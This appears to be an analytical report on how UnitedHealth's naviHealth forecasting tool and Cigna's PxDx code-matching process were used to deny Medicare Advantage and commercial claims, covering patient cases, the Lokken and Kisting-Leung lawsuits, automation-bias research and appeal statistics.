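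The result depends on which kind of average the program uses. These patients need a mean of 20 days, which is above the median because a few stays are long. If the program forecast 20 days for each patient, the forecasts would add up to the 200 days the group needs, and a coordinator could meet the target without ending anyone's stay early. STAT reported that the projected stay is based on an average but did not specify which kind.

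Even then, many coordinators would meet or miss the target by luck. If the forecast is the mean and patients vary as much as these ten do, a coordinator with 27 patients, like the one with the broken-shoulder case, would typically see their average stay differ from the forecast by about 10 percent by chance. Over a year, with nearly 500 patients, the typical difference would still be about 2 percent. A 1 percent target might therefore be reasonable for the whole company but makes little sense for one person. The spokesperson described the target as company-wide, but STAT found it in a document that listed an individual coordinator's goals for 2023.

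Medicare law has long required insurers to look at the individual patient. In 1987, in *Fox v. Bowen*, a judge ruled that nursing-home patients have a right to an individualized assessment of their need for daily physical therapy, and that the government cannot allow denials based on unauthorized blanket rules. NaviHealth says its physicians meet that standard. One of its training documents suggested that when a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave, coordinators should explain that the forecast already compared the patient with similar people. The document added, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company said the document was meant to draw out evidence from nursing homes. The question is fair if the coordinator listens to the answer, since half the patients in the example are different in the way that matters.

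### Frances Walter and Dolores Millam

In 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old who lived alone in Wisconsin, went to a nursing home with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth, and NH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. The insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Her medical notes from that month show that her pain was at the top of the scale and that she could not dress herself, use the bathroom or push a walker without help.

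Walter stayed and appealed. She spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid to continue her treatment. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of care. She died in December 2022.

According to records that STAT obtained, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate two days before the denial, while arguing that Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria. This appears to conflict with UnitedHealth's position that physicians do not rely on the tool. However, UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth, and the insurer was another company, Security Health Plan, so the case is weaker evidence about what UnitedHealthcare's reviewers did later. Security Health Plan declined to discuss the case, citing privacy law.

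Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member, broke her leg in the summer of 2020, just after the purchase. After surgery, she entered a Wisconsin nursing home on August 3. Her doctor had ordered her to keep off the leg for at least six weeks, but the algorithm predicted a stay of only 15 days, until about August 18. A couple of days later, at four o'clock on a Friday afternoon, she received notice that payment had ended. She still could not put weight on her leg, and staff were moving her with a mechanical lift.

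Millam lost her first two appeals. Livanta, the outside organization that reviewed her case for Medicare, found no medical issues that required daily skilled nursing. She stayed until late October, and her bill reached almost $40,000. In November a judge ruled that the insurer had given no good reason to deny care to a patient who was still "a safety risk", and ordered full payment. UnitedHealthcare declined to discuss the case, citing privacy.

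Both women won, but only after they had received the care and faced the bills. A patient who can't take that risk goes home, and a judge can't order payment for treatment the patient never received. These cases show that the process can fail badly, but they reached reporters through lawyers and families who had fought the denials, so they aren't a random sample and can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

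Winning an appeal during the stay may not help for long. A former coordinator said her supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the review could start again. She said another denial nearly always followed. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in July 2022 and lost a third days after the second. He arrived home with a fever, and the next morning he did not know who he was. He spent three weeks in the hospital with bacterial meningitis. A nurse on site might have noticed the illness sooner, but the timing doesn't establish that leaving the nursing home made it worse. NaviHealth said it may issue repeated denials because an obstacle to going home, such as the lack of a wheelchair ramp, has been resolved, or because it disagrees with the outside reviewer.

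The company also treated appeals as a business problem. Supervisors tracked how many appeals each coordinator's patients filed and asked coordinators to find out why. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that in December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to be appealed. The group's stated goal was to make the correct decision earlier. The Subcommittee worried that the company would focus on the patients most likely to complain and not give the same help to others whose denials were equally bad.

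### What drove UnitedHealthcare's denial rate

UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9 percent of requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. By these rates, skilled nursing denials would have risen from about 3,000 a year to 34,000. The Subcommittee found no sign that members had become healthier or needed less care. Medicare had not tightened its criteria, and had relaxed some during the pandemic.

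nH Predict may not explain these figures, even though naviHealth was taking over this work at the time. The figures count refusals to admit patients, whereas the tool is mainly used to forecast how long a stay will last. The rates for different insurers and kinds of facility also don't fit that explanation very well.

| Share of admission requests denied | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |
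| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation facilities | 43.6% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 83.7% |
| Humana, skilled nursing facilities | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| CVS, skilled nursing facilities | 18.8% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's denials also rose sharply for rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals, where UnitedHealth Group says naviHealth does not use nH Predict. These facilities account for about 40 percent of UnitedHealthcare's additional denials. Humana had worked with naviHealth since 2017, yet its denial rate for skilled nursing fell slightly. UnitedHealthcare's ninefold rise began from a very low rate and still left its rate below CVS's.

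The dates are also uncertain. The Subcommittee calls 2022 naviHealth's first full year managing post-acute care for UnitedHealthcare, but UnitedHealth told the court that naviHealth began some of this work in July 2019. If the earlier date applies to skilled nursing, the denial rate kept rising for years after the tool was introduced. That would point to later policy changes, although a gradual rollout could produce the same pattern.

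In December 2023 STAT reported on one such policy, which could raise denials without any algorithm. Internal rules prevented naviHealth's nurses and therapists from approving skilled nursing care for certain patients, including most permanent nursing-home residents and some people with dementia. They had to send these requests to physicians, who usually denied them, according to one current and one former employee. NaviHealth said these cases were complex and needed a physician's judgment, and it disputed that physicians almost always denied them. It lifted the restrictions in November 2023.

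Some evidence suggests that the tool also influenced admissions. A January 2022 presentation described a coordinator who "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement for a hospital patient. UnitedHealthcare told the Subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions. Two current or former employees told STAT that naviHealth used the algorithm to screen requests for skilled nursing until the summer of 2023. UnitedHealth says its physicians never relied on the tool to deny these requests, and that coordinators have not used it in any part of prior authorization since May 2023. That statement does not rule out some use by coordinators before then.

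The evidence suggests that UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth became stricter about post-acute care in general. The algorithm may have contributed to the rise in skilled nursing denials, but it probably does not explain most of the overall increase in denials.

### Whether shorter stays hurt patients

Health economists counter that nursing homes earned large profits for decades by keeping patients as long as they could, and sometimes billed Medicare for care that patients did not need or never received. Scully recalled that many Medicare Advantage patients used to spend 20 days in a nursing home, "just like Pavlov's bell", because the rules allowed it. Patients had to start sharing the cost on day 21, so if stays tended to end just before then, some people were probably staying for reasons other than their health.

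Most people would also rather recover at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. Patrick Conway, a former chief medical officer of Medicare who took charge of the Optum division that included naviHealth, made this argument for shorter stays. He and colleagues at Optum reported in 2022 that naviHealth saved more than 20 percent on an average episode of care. STAT estimated that UnitedHealth was saving several hundred million dollars a year. Savings of that size could come from cutting a lot of waste or from ending many stays too soon.

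Studies of patients' health are therefore more informative. Some favor the insurers, including the 2018 hip-fracture study by Amit Kumar and colleagues that the Subcommittee cites. NaviHealth was managing care for more than 2 million people by 2015, so studies from this period may include some of its patients.

But the 2018 study predates Optum's purchase and the 3 percent and 1 percent targets. An average can also hide harm to a minority. In the ten-patient example, a cutoff at day 17 doesn't affect half the group and barely affects the patient who needs 18 days. If the patients who need 30 and 44 days do much worse at home while many others benefit from leaving sooner, the average readmission rate could still improve.

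NaviHealth could investigate this with its own records. Some of its physicians presumably end payment more readily than others. If the company assigns cases to them roughly at random, researchers could compare the later health of similar patients who had strict or lenient physicians. That would isolate the effect of losing coverage much better than comparing two insurance programs. As of 2023, naviHealth had published no scientific study of how nH Predict performs in practice, and could not point to any peer-reviewed study that checked the predicted discharge dates against patients' outcomes.

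### The lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Humana

Gene Lokken, a Wisconsin man with a UnitedHealthcare plan, went to the hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. His estate is the lead plaintiff in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a proposed class action filed on November 14, 2023, the day STAT reported the 1 percent target. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny care, and that the tool has a 90 percent error rate. That figure depends heavily on how one counts appeals.

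In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith continue. Both depend on whether UnitedHealthcare followed its Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out a member's benefits, which states that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make decisions about claims. The plaintiffs could therefore win without proving that any patient needed another day of care, and a victory for UnitedHealth would not show that its denials were medically right.

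The plaintiffs' main measure of damages follows the same logic. They argue that members paid for a review by clinicians and got something worth less, so everyone in the class overpaid for insurance. UnitedHealth wants to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars customers from suing over a price that a company has filed with a regulator, here through its yearly Medicare bids. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs objected that UnitedHealth had raised this defense far too late. They also cited an earlier case in which the doctrine did not apply because the company had not disclosed the disputed practice to the regulator.

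The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of March 9 may be the most important ruling for outsiders because it settled what evidence UnitedHealth must hand over. The company must produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. It must also produce documents on the savings it expected in post-acute care when it bought naviHealth, and on its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the tool. The order also covers records of coordinators' and medical directors' performance evaluations, pay and discipline going back to November 2017, which could show whether the targets were enforced as former employees described.

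The court did not require UnitedHealth to turn over the tool's source code, data or rules, or the medical guidelines behind it, because the court did not see how they were relevant to the contract claims. So the plaintiffs may learn what managers wanted from the forecast but be unable to test whether it was sound. The court also excluded documents about rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals, because the plaintiffs offered no evidence that naviHealth used the tool there.

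UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4, again denies nearly all the allegations. It lists 23 defenses, now including the filed-rate doctrine. Another defense is that each patient's claim depends on highly individual facts, which would make the case unsuitable for a class action. The plaintiffs respond that the denials have the systematic use of nH Predict in common. By the time of this filing, estates had replaced two more plaintiffs, Carol Clemens and William Hull.

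In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to certify the class. UnitedHealth's opposition is due in March 2027, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Elkins set these dates in May, but they may have changed, because the Georgetown Law Litigation Tracker lists further scheduling orders in August and September.

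Humana members filed a similar class action against the company soon after STAT's reports. One of the families involved is Susan Hagood's. She was 80 when she was hospitalized in North Carolina in late 2022 with kidney failure and other problems. Her doctors recommended a long-term acute care hospital, but Humana would pay only for a nursing home, where she developed sepsis. According to her son, Humana stopped paying for the nursing home after two weeks. An administrative law judge rejected the family's appeal, unlike the judges in Walter's and Millam's cases. It is unclear whether naviHealth's rules affected Humana's refusal to pay for the hospital. Humana says that it uses "augmented intelligence" to speed up and approve requests, and that only physicians deny them.

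## Doctors who sign off on denials in batches: Cigna's PxDx

Humana, UnitedHealth and CVS all say that only physicians refuse care on medical grounds. How much this protects patients depends on what the physician does before signing. At Cigna, doctors signed hundreds of thousands of refusals in batches, using a claims process called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"). ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described the process in March 2023, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees.

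### A list that made small denials worthwhile

PxDx applies after treatment, when the bill arrives. Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses for which it considers each one necessary. Software compares the procedure code on a claim with the diagnosis code. If the pair is on the list, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the software flags the claim for denial and sends it to one of Cigna's medical directors. Former employees said the medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening any patient's file. "We literally click and submit," one former employee said, adding that 50 denials took about 10 seconds.

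PxDx applies a fixed rule, not a learned model. It predicts nothing and doesn't change as it processes more claims. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described it as "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It's fair to say that PxDx isn't artificial intelligence, but a procedure for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense.

Nothing in PxDx is trained to maximize a score, so the software can't hack a reward by itself. But people at Cigna weighed projected savings when they decided what to put on the list. Cigna also relied on a doctor's signature, the same safeguard that other insurers cite for their predictive models. That safeguard is easier to examine here because the software is simple.

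Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, developed PxDx after Cigna recruited him in 2010 to find savings. An ordinary medical denial went through a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna paid many small claims without reviewing them because a review would have cost more than the bill. Muney said his group had already built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare.

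The calculation resembles the one behind CVS's automatic approvals. If a review costs $300 and the test costs $350, reviewing the claim saves money only if the chance of a refusal is at least 86 percent. If the review instead takes 1.2 seconds of a doctor's time, which costs 5 cents at $150 an hour, it saves money at almost any chance of a refusal.

In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the PxDx list. The test can reveal nerve damage from diabetes or autoimmune disease, and Cigna was paying every claim for it. Officials estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs. That is roughly $135 per denial, probably less than an ordinary review would have cost. Cigna added the test, although officials had acknowledged in their presentation that the denials would "create a negative customer experience"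 and could leave patients paying more.

Some of those 17,800 tests may well have been useless. Muney said the list was meant to stop payment for unnecessary or even harmful care, and that it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. But the savings estimate would be the same whether or not the refused tests were useless.

### 300,000 denials in 100 hours

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the documents. At that pace, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At three minutes each, they would take 15,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for more than 40 people.

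One medical director denied about 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average pace. Two colleagues denied more than 80,000 and more than 63,000 in the same period. Together, the three doctors signed most of the denials.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarized its case, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another. It said medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim" before agreeing to a denial.

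Even if Cigna is right about the time, a doctor who looks at the procedure, the diagnosis and the policy is repeating a comparison the software has already made. The doctor can confirm that the software matched the codes correctly, which it presumably almost always does. But the doctor would usually need the medical record to find out whether the patient needed the test despite the mismatch, and Cigna does not list the record among the things its directors reviewed. Two former Cigna doctors said the flagged claims lacked even basic facts such as the patient's gender.

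### Cigna's defense

Cigna said on a web page titled *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks. According to Cigna, the denials make up less than 1 percent of all its claims. The company also said that nobody goes without care, because the review follows treatment, and that a doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code.

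These percentages are compatible with ProPublica's count. If 300,000 denials were 6 percent of the claims PxDx checked, it checked about 5 million in two months, and Cigna paid the other 4.7 million.

Cigna's claim that PxDx speeds up payment is less convincing. It may be true of tests that staff used to review by hand. But Cigna had been paying for the nerve test without any review, and Muney said the company had done the same with many other small claims. "They were paying all these claims before. Then they weren't," said Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers.

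The company also says that it modeled PxDx largely on Medicare, which refuses claims that lack an appropriate diagnosis code. ProPublica reported that Medicare's automatic system blocks wrongly coded claims but does not reject payment on medical grounds. That difference is small when the coding error is a diagnosis that doesn't justify the test. Still, the comparison justifies the PxDx list better than it justifies having doctors sign the denials. A payer can refuse a claim by rule and admit that no doctor considered it, but Cigna sent patients letters under a doctor's name saying that their tests were not medically necessary.

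Muney thought PxDx had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars". Cigna says the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and that it does not profit from denials. That is plausible when an employer pays its workers' claims, though saving clients money also makes Cigna's services easier to sell. When Cigna itself insures the members, it is the first to benefit from an unpaid claim.

Cigna says patients who see doctors in its network should not receive a bill after a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with bone pain, was billed for a $350 vitamin D test after Cigna refused to pay for it, even though the test found a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found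 the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

Cigna's general argument about vitamin D testing is reasonable. It accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes for the test and cites research that testing other patients does not improve their treatment. RACmonitor's trade commentary *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* also objected to the choice of this case, but accepted that insurers refuse some claims they should pay. The patient's doctor's office may have used the wrong code, which a person reading the file could have noticed. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so for most of them no one would check the claim again after the medical director signed the denial.

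### *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

Cigna members filed a proposed class action in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. They alleged that Cigna had promised that a doctor would decide their claims but had a computer do it instead. Judge Dale Drozd's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), issued that March, allowed about half of the case to proceed.

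Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the care in dispute. Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, also could not sue over PxDx because Cigna gave evidence that it had not used the process on their insurance claims. Cigna said it sends a separate letter with every PxDx denial and had sent none to these three, and they had no evidence to the contrary.

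The other three could continue with a claim that Cigna breached its fiduciary duty, here its legal duty to follow the terms of the employee health plans it administers. According to the complaint, the plans said a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna replied that its doctors did decide, because they used PxDx. Drozd rejected this argument, holding that the plain language of the plans does not let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

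Two plaintiffs could also pursue a claim under California law, which allows only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Drozd wrote that, on the facts alleged, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't oversee the algorithm. Because a judge has to assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, the ruling interprets the promise of a doctor's decision but doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did.

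In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm. It admitted using the process to pay for common, inexpensive tests and "to determine whether claims for certain services are medically necessary". The plaintiffs may rely on that phrase, but Cigna can respond that the process includes the medical director.

The case shrank further in August 2026, when Abdulhussein Abbas withdrew, according to the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). That leaves Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, and only Dababneh still has a claim under the California law. The plaintiffs are sharing evidence with *Snyder v. Cigna*, a similar case in Connecticut, and Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on August 24, the two sides proposed October 29 as the date for the plaintiffs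 to request class certification. Cigna would respond in January 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027.

As in the UnitedHealth case, the remaining legal claims are about who made the decision, not whether the care was necessary. The documents and testimony could show how long the doctors spent on the denials and what was on their screens.

### What makes human review a real check

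A reviewer can catch a program's mistakes only if she has time to look for them and can see information the program did not use, which for a medical claim usually means the patient's record. She must also be able to disagree without putting herself at a disadvantage. If any of these conditions is missing, her signature may add very little to the program's decision.

According to former employees, PxDx didn't give doctors enough time or access to the patient's record. Van Terheyden's first appeal suggests that access to the record isn't enough by itself. The second Cigna doctor cited his records but still refused payment, apparently because they did not contain the diagnosis that the policy required. A reviewer who may only apply the list again can't meaningfully disagree with it.

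Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, though it says they have no incentive to deny claims. Measuring speed favored denial because the software had already marked every case for denial, so signing was the quickest way to clear one. A doctor who stopped to request a record would have fallen behind. ProPublica did not report that slow doctors lost pay or their jobs, whereas former naviHealth coordinators said they could be fired for missing their targets.

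Reviewers with enough time and information are still prone to automation bias, a well-documented tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 to 46 percent.

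A randomized trial found a smaller effect among doctors who had been taught to be careful. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those physicians averaged 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others.

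Both experiments tested diagnosis, and a doctor reviewing claims for an insurer may behave differently. But the bad advice misled some of the physicians in Pakistan even though they had more than twelve minutes per case and all the relevant facts. A bigger problem with PxDx than automation bias may be that a doctor who sees only the codes has little evidence that could contradict the software.

An insurer could test its reviewers by slipping into the batches marked for denial some claims that independent doctors had already judged payable, with the full record attached, and counting how many the reviewers approved. It would learn more from this than from how often reviewers overrule the software, since a rate near zero could mean that the software is nearly always right or that the reviewers aren't checking the claims.

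Careful review of a $350 test may cost nearly as much as the test, which is why Cigna used to pay such claims without reviewing them. It could do that again for tests that are rarely unnecessary. For other tests, it could ask the doctor's office for a more accurate code before denying a claim, which would cost little and correct some mistakes without waiting for the patient to appeal.

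## How wrongful denials are measured, and why few are corrected

Outsiders usually judge an insurer's denials by the results of appeals, which reveal little about how many denials are wrong. Patients appeal only about one in nine Medicare Advantage denials, and those who appeal may differ a lot from those who don't. Appeals also correct few of the wrongful denials, so the insurer keeps most of the money it saved.

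### Denials and appeals in Medicare Advantage

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part, 7.7 percent of the total, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of these denials, up from 7.5 percent in 2019, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 percent of the denials they reconsidered. There were roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, while about 3.6 million denials went unappealed.

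KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor later sent with the appeal, so a reversal does not always mean the first reviewer made a mistake. The patient waits for care either way, but missing paperwork and bad judgment need different remedies, and the public data do not separate them.

Denial rates are just as hard to interpret. Traditional Medicare denied 22.9 percent of requests for approval in 2024, about three times the Medicare Advantage rate. But it requires approval for only a few services, including some with a history of overuse, so a high rate is not surprising. Private insurers also differ in how often they require approval. The last column of this table shows KFF's 2024 figures for requests multiplied by the denial rates.

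| Insurer | Requests per member | Share denied | Denials per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

UnitedHealth's denial rate was three times Elevance's, but members of both companies faced about the same number of denials. UnitedHealth requires approval for fewer services and exempts some doctors, so doctors never submit many of the easily approved requests that would lower its rate.

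In 2026 a federal disclosure rule made insurers in several markets publish their own prior authorization figures for the first time. Hughes (2026) reported in *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* that denial rates ranged from 2 to 25 percent, but that range covers three kinds of insurance. The lowest rate belongs to L.A. Care, a Medicaid insurer, and the highest to the plans Centene sells to individuals on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. Among the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers, denials of non-urgent requests ranged from 5 percent at Elevance to 17 percent at UnitedHealth, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

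KFF's average denial rate for those six insurers in 2025 was 12 percent for non-urgent requests and 10 percent for urgent ones. These averages aren't directly comparable with the 2024 average of 7.7 percent because KFF calculated them differently. Insurers don't have to publish how many requests they received, so KFF weighted each 2025 rate by enrollment. This gives a large insurer with few requests, such as UnitedHealth, more influence on the average than weighting by requests would. If two plans of equal size had the 2024 figures of UnitedHealth and Elevance, the average of their denial rates would be 8.5 percent, although together they would have denied 6.4 percent of requests.

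The 67 percent overturn rate for 2025 is the same kind of average, so it doesn't show that appeals became less successful. The new data also omit the number of appeals. Basic figures can also conflict. KFF's *Insurers' Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* says UnitedHealthcare reported on its website that it approved 95 percent of Medicare Advantage requests. That is hard to reconcile with KFF's later figure of 17 percent denied, unless the company counted or averaged the requests differently.

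### The 90 percent and 0.2 percent claims

The 90 percent error rate that the Lokken plaintiffs attribute to nH Predict first appeared in their *Class Action Complaint* (2023). The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) bases the figure on appeals, alleging "upon information and belief" that insurers or judges reverse over 90 percent of denials. Lawyers use that phrase for something their clients believe but can't yet prove. UnitedHealth Group's *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025) denies the allegation and adds that the figure seems to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market, not just UnitedHealth's plans.

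Even if accurate, a 90 percent reversal rate on appeal doesn't show how many of all denials were wrong. Suppose an insurer makes 1,000 denials, and patients appeal 100 and win 90. Nobody has checked the other 900. From the appeals alone, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9 percent, if those 900 were all correct, to 99 percent, if they were all wrong.

People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, so the overturn rate is probably higher than the share of all denials that are wrong. But appealing also takes energy and often help from family. Some of the sickest patients have neither, so they may never file an appeal they would easily have won.

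The 90 percent figure also measures denials, but an error rate for nH Predict would have to cover all its forecasts, including those that led to no dispute. The tool is mainly used to decide when to review a stay that has already begun. Acentra, which reviews nursing-facility discharge appeals for many insurers' members, sided with patients only about half the time.

The complaint also alleges that UnitedHealth knows only about 0.2 percent of policyholders will appeal. It cites a study of a different market, KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021*, which found that people with those plans appealed less than 0.2 percent of denied in-network claims and that insurers upheld 59 percent of the denials people appealed. In Medicare Advantage, the share appealed was more than 50 times as high in 2024. The complaint therefore combines a low appeal rate from the marketplaces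 with a high overturn rate from elsewhere.

People still rarely appeal denials by ACA Marketplace insurers. In 2024 they appealed at least 262,982 of about 85 million denied in-network claims, or 0.3 percent, and insurers upheld 66 percent of the appealed denials, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Many of the 85 million denials were probably not worth appealing, since only 5 percent of the reasons insurers gave concerned medical necessity, while 25 percent were administrative, such as a duplicate claim.

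UnitedHealth also denies the 0.2 percent allegation. The plaintiffs are right that most patients do not appeal, but neither number measures how often nH Predict is wrong.

### What the Inspector General found

An auditor can avoid relying on who appeals by sampling all denials and reading the files. The health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Of 247 sampled requests denied during one week in June 2019, 33, or 13 percent, met Medicare's coverage rules. The office also checked denied payment requests for care that patients had already received. O'Reilly's *How Medicare Advantage plans wrongly deny prior auth requests* reports that 18 percent of these met both Medicare's coverage rules and the insurer's billing rules.

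Healthcare Finance News reported that insurers sometimes applied clinical criteria that Medicare's rules do not contain. Ropes & Gray's *Medicare Advantage Regulatory Scrutiny Keeps Pace with Growth* (2022) also lists human and software errors among the causes of wrongful denials. A common problem in post-acute care was that insurers claimed a patient could manage with a lower level of care, such as home visits, when that was not enough.

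The insurers' trade association, AHIP, called the sample "extraordinarily small", according to a legal commentary co-written by Arushi Pandya. If the 247 cases were a simple random sample, the true share of that week's denials that were wrongful was probably between 9 and 18 percent. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the share across the market was neither negligible nor anywhere near 90 percent. A bigger limitation is that the sample predates the sharp rise in UnitedHealthcare's denials of post-acute care.

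If 13 percent of denials were still wrong in 2024, that would be more than half a million wrongful denials. A larger audit, of about 1,100 randomly chosen denials, would shrink the margin of error to roughly two percentage points either way at little cost. An insurer could complete this audit in a year by having independent doctors read four or five files each working day.

The Inspector General's two 2026 reports cover many more patients but count decisions without checking whether they were right. They use June 2024 data from 19 companies with 29.3 million members, about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage enrollment, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for post-acute and long-term care professionals.

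| Requests for admission, June 2024 | Share denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facilities | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 65% | 36% | 36% |

Among the three kinds of facility, patients won appeals less often where they appealed more often. This could be because the strongest cases are appealed first, but the three kinds of facility also have different admission criteria.

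The largest insurers had some of the highest denial rates. For long-term care hospitals, Aetna denied 80 percent of requests, Humana 72 percent and UnitedHealthcare 71 percent, compared with an average of 42 percent among the other 16 companies, according to the trade outlet Fierce Healthcare. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* shows that overturn rates for denials of rehabilitation facility care ranged from 14 to 86 percent by company. Patients' needs probably don't differ that much between insurers, so the range may reflect how each company handles appeals as well as how many mistakes it makes.

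NaviHealth processed half of all requests for skilled nursing and denied 14 percent of them, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). Insurers that did this work themselves denied 11 percent. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers overturned 97 percent. UnitedHealth overturned 99.7 percent of its appealed skilled nursing denials, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* from Becker's Payer Issues.

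These numbers don't confirm the 90 percent claim in the Lokken complaint. They concern admissions, and UnitedHealth says naviHealth's coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization in May 2023, a year before the data begin. HHS OIG concludes more cautiously that insurers initially denied some patients necessary care and that the unappealed denials are a cause for concern.

Insurers may also reverse some denials just to end the dispute. KFF explains that losing at the automatic outside review hurts a Medicare Advantage plan's quality rating. Medicaid and marketplace plans, which face no automatic outside review, overturned only 47 and 43 percent of appealed denials in 2025. When almost every appeal succeeds, as at UnitedHealth, only the case files could show whether the first reviews were wrong, new documents settled the cases, or the company decided they were not worth fighting.

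AHIP called the 2026 findings on skilled nursing flawed as well, according to Patrick Connole.

### What an insurer saves by wrongly refusing care

Let *C* be the cost of the care an insurer refuses, *a* the chance that the patient appeals, *o* the chance that an appeal succeeds, and *k* the cost of handling the denial and any appeal. The insurer ends up paying for the care with probability *a* × *o*. Its expected saving is therefore

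*C*(1 − *a* × *o*) − *k*.

If patients appeal 10 percent of denials and win 80 percent of those appeals, the insurer would keep, on average, 92 percent of the cost of the care it denied, before handling costs. At the national rates for 2024, it would keep 91 percent.

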